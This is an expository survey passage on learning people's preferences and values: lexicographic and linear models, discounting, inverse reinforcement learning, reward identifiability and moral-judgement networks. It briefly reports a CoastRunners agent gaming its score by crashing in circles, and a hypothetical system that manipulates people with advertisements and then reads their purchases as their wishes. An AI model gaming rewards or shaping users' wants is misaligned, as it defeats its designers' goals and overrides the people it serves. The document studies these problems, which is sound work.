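| Importance of attributes | Preferred values | Questions needed, about | Finding a model that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed order | known in advance | 61 | polynomial time |
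| fixed order | unconditional | 81 | polynomial time |
| fixed order | conditional | 1.05 million | polynomial time |
| conditional | known in advance | 768,000 | polynomial time |
| conditional | unconditional | 768,000 | NP-complete |
| conditional | conditional | 1.8 million | polynomial time |

The large figures assume that the importance order or the preferred values can depend on every more important attribute.

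The program fits a model to past choices from the top down, at each step picking an attribute on which the choices not yet decided by earlier attributes do not contradict each other. Suppose the buyer chose a yellow laptop over a black one and a black desktop over a yellow one, each time with equal drives. A program that allows only unconditional preferences fails, because only colour differs within each pair and the two choices contradict each other on it. If the preferred colour may depend on the type, the program puts type first and gives colour two rows, one for each type.

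This method never has to backtrack in the five polynomial classes. In the remaining class, a preference it picks on one branch must hold on every other branch, so an early choice can block a later one.

A tree with conditional preferred values can fit a long list of choices and still predict badly, because the class of such trees has a high VC dimension. For 20 attributes, the VC dimension is 1,048,575 if the preferred values are conditional, compared with 20 if both the importance order and the preferred values are unconditional.

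If some recorded choices are mistakes, finding the model that fits the most choices is NP-complete in all six classes. *Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists* (Moussa and Liu, 2019) presents an exact method and a faster genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm came very close to the exact method's results and predicted new preferences better than a greedy method did.

### Priorities from sales records

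A program can also learn priorities from sales records alone. In *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences*, Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues (2022) share Gimenez and Mengin's assumption that people are more likely to buy what they rank higher. Fargier and colleagues look for the lexicographic order that gives the sold items the best average rank.

If each attribute has two values and the importance order is fixed, the program simply takes the more popular value of each attribute as the preferred one and puts the attributes with the most one-sided sales first. Suppose that out of 100 computers sold, 90 were laptops, 70 were yellow and 60 had writers. The best order is type, colour, drive, which gives the sold computers an average rank of 1 + 4 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.3 + 0.4 = 2.4 out of 8, compared with 3.3 for the reverse order.

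As with Gimenez and Mengin's method for CP-nets, the number of sales needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes. For an error of 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, Fargier and colleagues' bound is roughly 50,000 sales for 20 two-valued attributes and 80,000 sales for 1,000 attributes. But the error measures how much worse the average rank is as a share of all possible items, so with 20 attributes, an error of 5 per cent is about 52,000 places in the ranking.

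Fargier and colleagues also let one node of a tree contain several attributes. A node for both jacket and pants could rank the two matching combinations above the other two, which a tree with one attribute per node cannot do. They suspect that finding the best tree is NP-hard in general.

The method also assumes that all the sales come from one ranking. *Active Learning for Non-Parametric Choice Models* (Fransisca Susan, Golrezaei and colleagues, 2022) proves that if customers have different rankings, a shop may be unable to recover them even if it chooses which products to offer. Suppose half the customers in one town rank four products A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C. In another town, half rank them A, B, D, C and the other half B, A, C, D. Whichever products the shop offers, each gets the same share of sales in both towns. The shop could tell the towns apart by asking each customer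 to choose between A and B and then between C and D.

### Trade-offs and their weights

A linear utility can express that a large gain in comfort makes up for a small loss of punctuality. It gives an option with features x₁, …, x_m the score

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_m x_m,

and the user prefers the option with the higher score. Developers fit scores of this general kind to people's comparisons when they train language models. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, assume that every feature lies between 0 and 1, that the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and that the program knows how to calculate the features. If one of the features is "jacket and pants match", even a linear utility can represent Susan's matching rule.

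A program may be designed to predict the user's choices or to find her weights. If her answers contain no errors, a PAC learner can predict her choices from passive data, using on the order of (m + ln(1/δ))/ε random comparisons.

Finding the weights from passive data can be impossible. Suppose a traveller's recorded choices are all between two flights, one scoring 0.9 for comfort and 0.7 for punctuality, the other 0.3 and 0.5. A traveller who cares only about comfort always takes the first flight, and so does one who cares only about punctuality. Their weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so any estimate is at least 0.7 away from one of them. More choices of this kind would not help, because a program with the wrong weights would predict all of them correctly. It would then fail when the traveller had to choose between a comfortable flight that is often late and a punctual one that is cramped.

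Ge and colleagues use the same argument for any number of features. If one option in every pair is better in every respect, the program learns nothing about the weights from the choices. Passive data that contains trade-offs can narrow the weights down, but the program cannot ensure that the right trade-offs occur.

A program that chooses the pairs can. It can offer a flight that is better by 1 − t for comfort and worse by t for punctuality. The traveller takes it only if her weight on comfort is greater than t. If her true weight is 0.7, the search starts like this:

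| Gain in comfort | Loss in punctuality | Does she take it? | Her weight on comfort lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | yes | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | no | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 0.625 − 0.25 = 0.375 | 0.625 | yes | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 0.3125 | 0.6875 | yes | 0.6875 and 0.75 |

Ten questions narrow the range to less than 0.001. With m features, the program runs m − 1 such searches and needs on the order of m log(√m/ε) questions to get within a distance ε of the true weights. For ten features and a distance of 0.01, 72 questions are enough if each answer halves the range. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that an option with exactly the required features may be hard to construct.

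Errors in the answers change these results in both directions. In the common Bradley-Terry model, a user whose scores for two options differ by d chooses the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). When two options are nearly tied, the choice is almost a coin flip, so even prediction is infeasible from a log that contains only near ties. Ge and colleagues show that prediction is feasible again if the pairs are spread out well enough.

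The same errors can also reveal the weights. In the flight example, the traveller who cares only about comfort would take the better flight about 65 per cent of the time, and the one who cares only about punctuality about 55 per cent. A few hundred independent choices would be enough to distinguish them. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved that the weights can be learned passively under this model if the options vary enough in every direction. Learning them this way depends on the model describing the errors correctly.

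A program that chooses its own questions can deal with errors by repeating each question and taking the majority answer. Ge and colleagues conclude that this needs far fewer answers than passive learning under the Bradley-Terry model. Their formula does not support that conclusion, because both bounds grow at least as fast as 1/ε². For two features and a distance of 0.05, the formula gives tens of thousands of repetitions of each question. Errors are very common in this setting, where even a perfect option beats the worst possible one only 73 per cent of the time. Choosing the questions is therefore clearly better only when users answer reliably.

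### Choices over time

A program needs much less data if it knows how the weights are related. *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (Chase and Prasad, 2018) studies people who choose between plans that pay different amounts over T periods and who give later payments less weight. Under exponential discounting, the weight of a payment in period t is δ^t, where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that describes the person's patience. Under hyperbolic discounting, it is 1/(1 + αt), so an extra day's wait matters more if it starts today than if it starts a year from now. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting multiplies the exponential weight of every payment after the first period by a factor β.

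If the weights can fall in any pattern, the VC dimension is between T − 1 and T + 1. For the three standard models, it grows only as log₂ T. With exponential discounting, the difference in value between two plans is a polynomial in δ of degree at most T, with δ = 0 excluded, so at most T − 1 values of δ can reverse the choice. A set of N comparisons therefore has at most N(T − 1) + 1 patterns of answers, and shattering the set requires all 2^N. For 1,025 periods, this limits the VC dimension to 13, compared with at least 1,024 for unrestricted weights.

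With membership queries, the number of questions no longer depends on T, the number of periods. The program can ask whether the person would rather have 50 dollars now or 100 dollars one period later, and then adjust the smaller sum by binary search. If she is indifferent between 90 dollars now and 100 dollars later, δ is 0.9. Ten questions determine δ to within about 0.001. For quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the program can run one search on the first two periods to find βδ and another on the second and third to find δ.

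This only works if the program has the right formula. Suppose a person discounts hyperbolically with α = 1. A payment in period 2 is worth two-thirds as much to her as the same payment in period 1, but a payment in period 11 is worth 92 per cent as much as one in period 10. A program that assumed exponential discounting would set δ to two-thirds and badly underestimate her patience in later periods. One more question about those periods would expose the mistake.

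### Choosing a model

The table compares the models for users who answer without errors. In it, n is the number of attributes, m is the number of features, and ε is the permitted error.

| Model | What it can express | Comparing two options | Passive data | Chosen questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acyclic CP-net | conditional preferences, with many trade-offs left open | NP-hard in general, easy for swaps and trees | approximate learning from swaps if attributes have few parents | exact learning, efficient when combined with corrections |
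| CP-net with cycles | also mutual dependence, such as matching | PSPACE-complete | no general guarantee from Koriche and Zanuttini | exact learning from swaps if tables are complete and parents few |
| Lexicographic order | strict priorities | at most n steps | efficient, with VC dimension n | about n + log₂(n!) |
| Conditional lexicographic tree | priorities and preferences that depend on more important attributes | at most n steps | easy to fit, but may need on the order of 2^n examples | on the order of 2^n |
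| Linear utility | numerical trade-offs | one weighted sum for each option | predictions, but not always weights | weights, with about m log(√m/ε) |
| Exponential or hyperbolic discounting | trade-offs over time | one weighted sum for each plan | VC dimension about log₂ T | about log₂(1/ε) |

A few questions at the start of an interview can rule out some of these models. If Susan's preferred pants change with her jacket and her preferred jacket changes with her pants, no acyclic network fits. If the computer buyer says that type matters most, the program can ask her to choose between the worst laptop and the best desktop. If she takes the desktop, she does not treat type as a strict priority, and a linear utility may suit her better. If her preferred colour also depends on the type, the program has to add a feature for the combination of colour and type, because a linear utility gives each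 feature the same weight whatever the values of the others.

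## Observing and asking as ways to learn human values

A designer who gives an AI system a fixed goal may specify the wrong one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a program that played the racing game CoastRunners. It found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles, and it never finished the course. In value learning, the system instead has to work out what people want from what they do and say. Researchers usually represent a person's wants as a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning infers that function from the person's behaviour.

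The CP-net results apply only partly to learning human values. They assume that a user's preferences have a known form and that the user reports them correctly, at least most of the time. Under those assumptions, two networks that express different preferences always disagree about some swap, so observing the right choices would eventually identify the user's network. The fingerprint proof shows that a program may have to wait far too long to see those choices, but asking comparison questions can shorten the wait.

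Human values raise a further problem because two accounts of what a person wants may predict exactly the same observations. If they do, neither more data of the same kind nor faster computation can separate them. In the control panel example, even the worst series of corrections ends with one candidate, whereas here at least two would always remain.

### One behaviour, many explanations

What a person does depends on what she wants and how well she acts on it. Armstrong and Mindermann call whatever turns her wants into behaviour, including her biases and mistakes, her "planner". If R is her reward function and p is her planner, her behaviour is π = p(R). They ask whether an observer that knows π completely, and so can predict what she would do in every situation, can work out R.

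Observing a person's behaviour cannot by itself determine their reward function. For every behaviour π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π, because p can ignore R and always produce π.

Suppose a robot knows that Susan wears a red shirt when her jacket and pants match, and a white one when they differ. Several accounts of her preferences fit this pattern.

| What Susan might want | How she might act on it | Shirt when the colours match | Shirt when they differ |
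|---|---|---|---|
| red when they match, white when they differ | she picks what she wants | red | white |
| white when they match, red when they differ | she picks what she doesn't want | red | white |
| always red | she picks what she wants only when the colours match | red | white |
| nothing in particular | she follows a habit | red | white |

A robot that believed the second account would lay out a white shirt with an all-black outfit, to save her from her mistake.

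Leaving indifference aside, Susan can have four patterns of preference, because she may prefer either shirt in each of the two situations. She can also dress in four ways. A planner assigns a way of dressing to each pattern of preference, so there are 4⁴ = 256 planners. Whichever pattern she has, exactly 64 planners lead to the clothes she wears. If the robot starts with all 256 planners equally likely, regardless of her preferences, it learns nothing about which shirt she prefers, even after seeing everything she wears.

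Acting cautiously does not solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about regret, the gap between the reward a system achieves and the most it could have achieved. Whatever the system does, its regret is at least half of the largest possible under some reward function that the user's behaviour cannot rule out.

The theorem still applies when the robot asks Susan which shirt she prefers, because answering is also behavior. A planner could map a preference for the white shirt to the answer "red". The robot can learn her preference from her answer only if it assumes that people usually say what they want. That assumption is part of how the CP-net model defines a membership query.

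### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

"She wears what she likes" sounds simpler than "she wears the opposite of what she likes", so a preference for simple explanations might help us choose between them. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object.

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit the behaviour can run one on the other and get the behaviour. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
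2. A few extra lines of code turn the behaviour into a fitting pair. One such pair has a reward of zero for everything and a planner that repeats the behaviour. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward.
3. These empty explanations are therefore among the simplest that fit.

If a planner p and a reward R fit a person's behavior, so do the reward −R and a planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative. Reversing the pair takes only a short change, so the new pair is about as simple as the original, and we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

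Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a real person is probably much longer than the empty ones, because it must describe her biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the reversed pair does not depend on it.

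The result depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the right answer has a one-symbol name. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express steps such as "take the largest" briefly, as ordinary languages can. Counting running time as well as length still doesn't make simplicity identify the right answer. Measuring only the reward function or only the planner doesn't either, because the first empty pair has the simplest possible reward and the second has a very simple planner.

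### What Alice wants

Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a poker hand. Alice has a full house, kings and tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice may call because she wants money and infers from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may call because she wants Bob, hopes to flatter him by losing, and infers from his confidence that he has the tens.

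In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong accepts that in real life people could tell whether Alice loves Bob or money by watching how she responds when Bob flirts with her, or what she does if she glimpses his cards. But these observations help only because people already assume a great deal about one another. An agent could love Bob and yet act in every situation exactly as a money-lover would. People dismiss that possibility because humans aren't like that.

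People make much the same assumptions when they interpret each other. They tend to agree about who is angry, for example, and that drink impairs judgement. Armstrong therefore calls value learning "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". A system could adopt these assumptions instead of deriving them from observation.

One commenter objects that those assumptions are also hidden in people's heads, so inferring them from behaviour runs into the same theorem. Armstrong agrees that finding them is no easier than finding the preferences, but thinks both are possible if the system can look at how a person reaches a decision. For example, one poker program might calculate the odds from the cards and call if it expects to win, while another studies its opponent's behaviour and calls if it expects to lose. Both might call in the same hand, but reading their code would show the difference.

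Armstrong concedes that using neuroscience to read a human brain this way is mostly science fiction for now. The commenter adds that researchers would have to decide which of the models in Alice's head represent what she wants, since she also has models of what other people want.

I don't expect anyone to dispute the shared assumptions much for everyday choices, because a shop that assumes people mostly buy what they like will usually be right.

 

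Asking people about their values is least reliable where they make systematic mistakes, because they disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study of the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, in which participants disagreed about which choice was rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side.

### Two worlds with the same record

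In *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, Alpay and Alpay (October 2026) give a lower bound on the error this kind of ambiguity causes. They consider a program that advises someone based on an archive of diaries and messages. Suppose two possible worlds would produce any given archive with the same probability, but the person prefers action a₀ in one and a₁ in the other. Then any procedure that uses only the archive has an error rate of at least 1/2 in one of the two worlds.

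Since the archive looks the same in both worlds, the procedure's probability of recommending a₀ is the same in both, and so is its probability of recommending a₁. These two probabilities are its success rates in the two worlds. They add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is at most 1/2.

Susan's robot could not tell from its log whether she wanted a red or a white shirt with a white jacket and white pants. If the robot lays out red with probability 0.7, it errs 30 per cent of the time if she wants red and 70 per cent of the time if she wants white. Tossing a coin lowers the worst-case error rate to 50 per cent, and the robot can lower it further only with new information, which it could get by asking Susan one question.

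The bound applies to the worse of the two worlds. If nine in ten people with Susan's other habits preferred red, a robot that always chose red would be wrong about only one in ten of them. Alpay and Alpay present their proposition as a restricted version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. They note that reliable statements of preference, interventions or justified assumptions can all provide grounds for choosing between the two worlds.

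Their own example is a diarist who might join a church, decline, or postpone the decision. The messages and reported feelings are the same in two possible worlds, which differ only in a preference about commitment that the diarist has not yet expressed. Another description of a pleasant dinner with church members would not show which world the diarist is in. In their design, the program should answer "unresolved", which is different from recommending that the diarist postpone the decision.

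*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how a bias can make two different situations look the same to an observer. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two cafés, and an observer sees where she goes but not how the visits turn out. Visits to the first café go well 80 per cent of the time, and visits to the second 40 per cent. If she mistakes half of all good visits for bad ones, she perceives rates of 40 and 20 per cent. She then behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose cafés really have those rates.

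That bias is mild, because she still comes to favour the better café. In the extreme case, she mistakes every good visit for a bad one and vice versa. She then experiences good visits at rates of 20 and 60 per cent and comes to favour the worse café, just as an unbiased person would if those were the real rates. Biechy and colleagues proved that the two people are equally likely to make any given sequence of choices, whatever its length, provided that they start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way. They also trained standard classifiers on simulated sequences of up to 800 choices, and these identified the biased user 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

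### Learning a reward by choosing the tasks

A program that chooses the situations a person faces can remove much of the ambiguity, if she acts well on what she wants. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) divides a person's reward into a part specific to the task and a part she brings to every task. For example, a driver's task may be to park, but she also cares about not boxing in other cars. The program knows the task reward and must learn the rest.

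Suppose it wants to know how much she likes or dislikes each of several parking spots, on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with a reference spot worth 0. In each task, it attaches a known bonus to every spot, and she shows whether she would stay there or move to the reference spot. If she stays, her own value plus the bonus is at least 0. For a spot she values at −0.6, the search might begin like this:

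| Bonus | What she does | Her value lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | moves | −1 and 0 |
| 0.5 | moves | −1 and −0.5 |
| 0.75 | stays | −0.75 and −0.5 |
| 0.625 | stays | −0.625 and −0.5 |

After seven tasks, the program has estimated the value to within 0.01. Amin and colleagues proved that the number of tasks grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error, and does not depend on the number of spots. This is because each demonstration shows what she would do at every spot. With 1,000 spots, seven demonstrations contain 7,000 choices, so the method reduces the rounds of interaction more than it reduces her effort.

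If the program cannot choose the tasks, it may never learn the reward. When the same task comes up every day, it can copy the person's first demonstration and make no more mistakes, but it learns nothing about what she would want in other tasks. Amin and colleagues therefore bound the number of mistakes instead. For d unknown values, their algorithm makes at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) mistakes, which is about 1,570 for ten values and a tolerance ε of 0.01. An adversary who picks the tasks can force any algorithm to make a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε). As with the majority vote over CP-nets, a program can learn to predict well without identifying what the person wants.

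### Which rewards comparisons can identify

Even unlimited data may fit several reward functions. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which ones fit for several kinds of data. They treat the ambiguity as harmless if all of these reward functions would lead the system to do the same thing. The table gives some of their results for a single known environment. In every row, the rewards for events that cannot happen also remain unknown.

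| Unlimited data of this kind | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The best possible behaviour | any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Error-free comparisons between stretches of behaviour | at least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments everything but their order and which of them are zero |
| Comparisons with errors that follow a known formula | nothing more |
| Error-free choices between gambles over whole courses of events | the scale, and some of how the reward is spread over the steps |

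As with the traveller's weights on comfort and punctuality, a person's comparisons reveal more about their preferences when they contain some errors, because the error rate shows how strong a preference is. Skalse and colleagues warn that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the errors. Without information about how careful a person is, a program cannot distinguish a strong preference from a weak one answered carefully.

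A ranking alone may not be enough to choose under uncertainty. Suppose a traveller prefers a fast train to a slow one, and a slow one to a cancelled one. Scores of 10, 9 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 10, 1 and 0. She must choose between a slow train for certain and an even chance of a fast or a cancelled one. The gamble has an expected score of 5 under both sets of scores, but the slow train scores 9 under the first and 1 under the second, so the ranking doesn't determine which option is better for her. A CP-net has the same limitation, even if the program has learned it exactly. Asking her about the gamble would settle this choice.

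Rewards learned in one environment can also fail in another. Suppose taxis in one city arrive on time half the time, and a passenger's behaviour shows that she values taking one at 0 on average. She might value a punctual taxi at 1 and a late one at −1, or the other way round. In a city where taxis are always punctual, she should take one in the first case and avoid one in the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem affects every kind of data that depends only on such averages, including the behaviour in the first row of the table. Asking her whether she prefers a punctual taxi or a late one removes the ambiguity.

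Later work applies the same kind of analysis to the comparisons that developers use to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that these comparisons identify only differences in reward, so adding the same amount to every response's reward has no effect on them. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers a model that allows for disagreement between people by giving each response an average value and a spread. Comparisons alone cannot identify both because, for example, doubling all the averages and spreads leaves the probabilities of every comparison unchanged.

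The remedy is to ask instead whether a response passes a fixed threshold. Two thresholds are enough to determine the response's average and spread. If 84 per cent of people place it above a threshold at 0 and 50 per cent place it above one at 1, the average must be 1 and the standard deviation about 1. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) extends the analysis to comparisons with four possible answers.

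### When the answers share the bias

Asking questions resolves ambiguities that exist because a situation never came up, such as the all-white outfit, the gamble on the train or the punctual taxi. If a bias affects a person's answers in the same way as her choices, it remains after she is asked.

Suppose the driver gives every bonus twice the weight it deserves. She then stays at the spot she values at −0.6 whenever the bonus is at least 0.3. The binary search encounters no contradictions and returns −0.3 as her value. Repeating the tasks would produce the same wrong value. To correct the error, the program would need other evidence about how she treats bonuses.

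A wrong model of how people answer has a similar effect. Many methods assume that people compare two stretches of behaviour by adding up the rewards in each. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites experiments by Knox and colleagues in which regret predicted people's answers better than summed rewards did. Regret measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best available.

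A program can detect some biases by intervening. Biechy and colleagues studied confirmation bias, in which a person overlooks bad outcomes more often the more confident she is. In one simulation with four options, biased users lost 17 times as much reward as unbiased ones over 1,000 rounds, because many of them permanently settled on a poor option. The program can detect this bias by making an option fail repeatedly, since a biased user keeps returning to it after an unbiased one would have given up.

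In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to distinguish the two kinds of user almost completely. A gentler version, which interfered only when the user chose the option herself, took 27 rounds. The test cannot identify the café-goer who mistakes half of her good visits for bad ones, because she sees a forced failure exactly as an unbiased person would. It is still unknown whether passive observation could reveal confirmation bias.

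Biechy and colleagues do not propose the test for real use. They say that even 16 forced failures would frustrate people and reduce their trust, and that systems should never fabricate outcomes. They also simulated their users, so the figures do not show how quickly the test would work on people.

Language models can now run such interviews and tests. When Biechy and colleagues used one as the observer, its scores ranked a biased user above an unbiased one up to 92 per cent of the time, but it was less accurate when it had to label users as biased or unbiased. In auction experiments, Huang and colleagues compared language models that questioned bidders with an older way of asking. Neither study compares a language model that chooses its questions with one that learns from a record of the same person's choices.

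### When people accept cutting in line

Researchers have also used CP-nets to describe moral judgements. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked people when it is acceptable to cut in line. They recruited 407 participants online and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about a line at a deli, a bathroom or an airport security check. The 25 scenarios included a deli customer who has dropped a spoon and wants another, and a traveller whose flight leaves in 20 minutes.

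Participants said whether cutting was acceptable in each scenario. They rated how it would affect the person cutting, the people at the front, middle and back of the line, and everyone in the line combined. They also said what would happen if everyone in that situation cut in line. Half gave their ratings before their judgements, and the other half did the reverse.

The share of people who approved of cutting in line varied by degrees across scenarios, and no simple rule explained the results. People following "never cut" would have rejected every case, and "cut only if you don't want the main service" would have made each case clearly acceptable or clearly not. Of all the ratings, the answers about everyone cutting in line tracked the judgements most closely, while the benefit to the person cutting had no detectable influence.

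Judgements about the airport also differed from those about the deli and the bathroom. Awad and colleagues conclude that people sometimes judge by the location alone. But the study tested different reasons for cutting in line at each location, so the reasons may explain part of the difference.

An ordinary CP-net can represent a person who never lets anyone cut in line at an airport and elsewhere lets people cut only when he has time. It cannot represent his estimate of how much the people in line would suffer. Awad and colleagues therefore designed SEP-nets, in which scenario variables describe the situation, evaluation variables hold estimates such as the harm to the first person in line, and preference variables hold the judgement. Only the preference variables have preference tables. An arrow directly from the scenario to the judgement represents a quick, rule-based decision, and a path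 through the evaluations represents a slower one.

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, a summary of the later work, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) report that the better of two versions of such a network predicted individual judgements correctly 78.7 per cent of the time, compared with 71.2 per cent for a support vector machine, a standard classification method. They say the model outperforms standard methods, but XGBoost, another standard method, also reached 78.7 per cent, though the network trained about five times faster.

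The program filled each row of the preference table with the most common answer in its training data, so it learned what a group tends to accept rather than what each member accepts. Awad and colleagues describe the study as a contribution to descriptive ethics, which studies what people believe is right, not whether they are correct.

### Whether there are stable values to find

All of these methods assume that a person has values before anyone observes or questions her, which critics doubt. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people judge their own values differently when questions come in a different order. In the kidney study, participants did not always give the same answer to a repeated question. If someone has no settled ranking, exact identification is impossible, and a program may record whatever she happened to say first as her value.

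The evidence is mixed. In the line-cutting study, question order had no detectable effect on judgements in any of the 25 scenarios, but each order had only about 50 participants per location, so the study could have missed small effects.

One reply is that some changes in people's choices come from learning. A person who orders a different dish on each visit to a new restaurant may have steady tastes but still be learning which dish suits them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer such a person's preferences, whereas most earlier methods assumed that the way a person behaves stays fixed. This reply does not cover people whose tastes change.

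Another approach is to define a person's values as what she would conclude with much more time and information. A commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* offers this as a rough definition, but admits that it doesn't help the person doing the reflecting. Armstrong prefers to start from the partial judgements people make when they imagine a situation and label one outcome better than another. A system would combine these judgements and give weight to what people want their own preferences to be. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting one. Armstrong would keep even the overruled preference, with a very low weight, because he worries about where a habit of discarding preferences might lead.

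A system can also aim for less than a complete ranking. Skalse and colleagues' test requires only that the remaining possibilities lead to the same decision, and a CP-net can leave a row blank where the user has no settled preference. A program that reports a preference as unresolved can ask again when the choice arises.

If questions help form people's answers, a program that chooses its questions also has some power over what people come to want. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they like the products. They show that a system can expect to gain by changing a person's behaviour if it gives even a little weight to the possibility that the new behaviour reflects her real wishes.

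Alpay and Alpay's design keeps a person's diary separate from the rules that govern decisions made for her. Only her explicit instruction can change those rules, not a diary sentence such as "I should agree." She may replace the instruction later if her preferences change. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that her signature on it does not prove that she gave it free from pressure.
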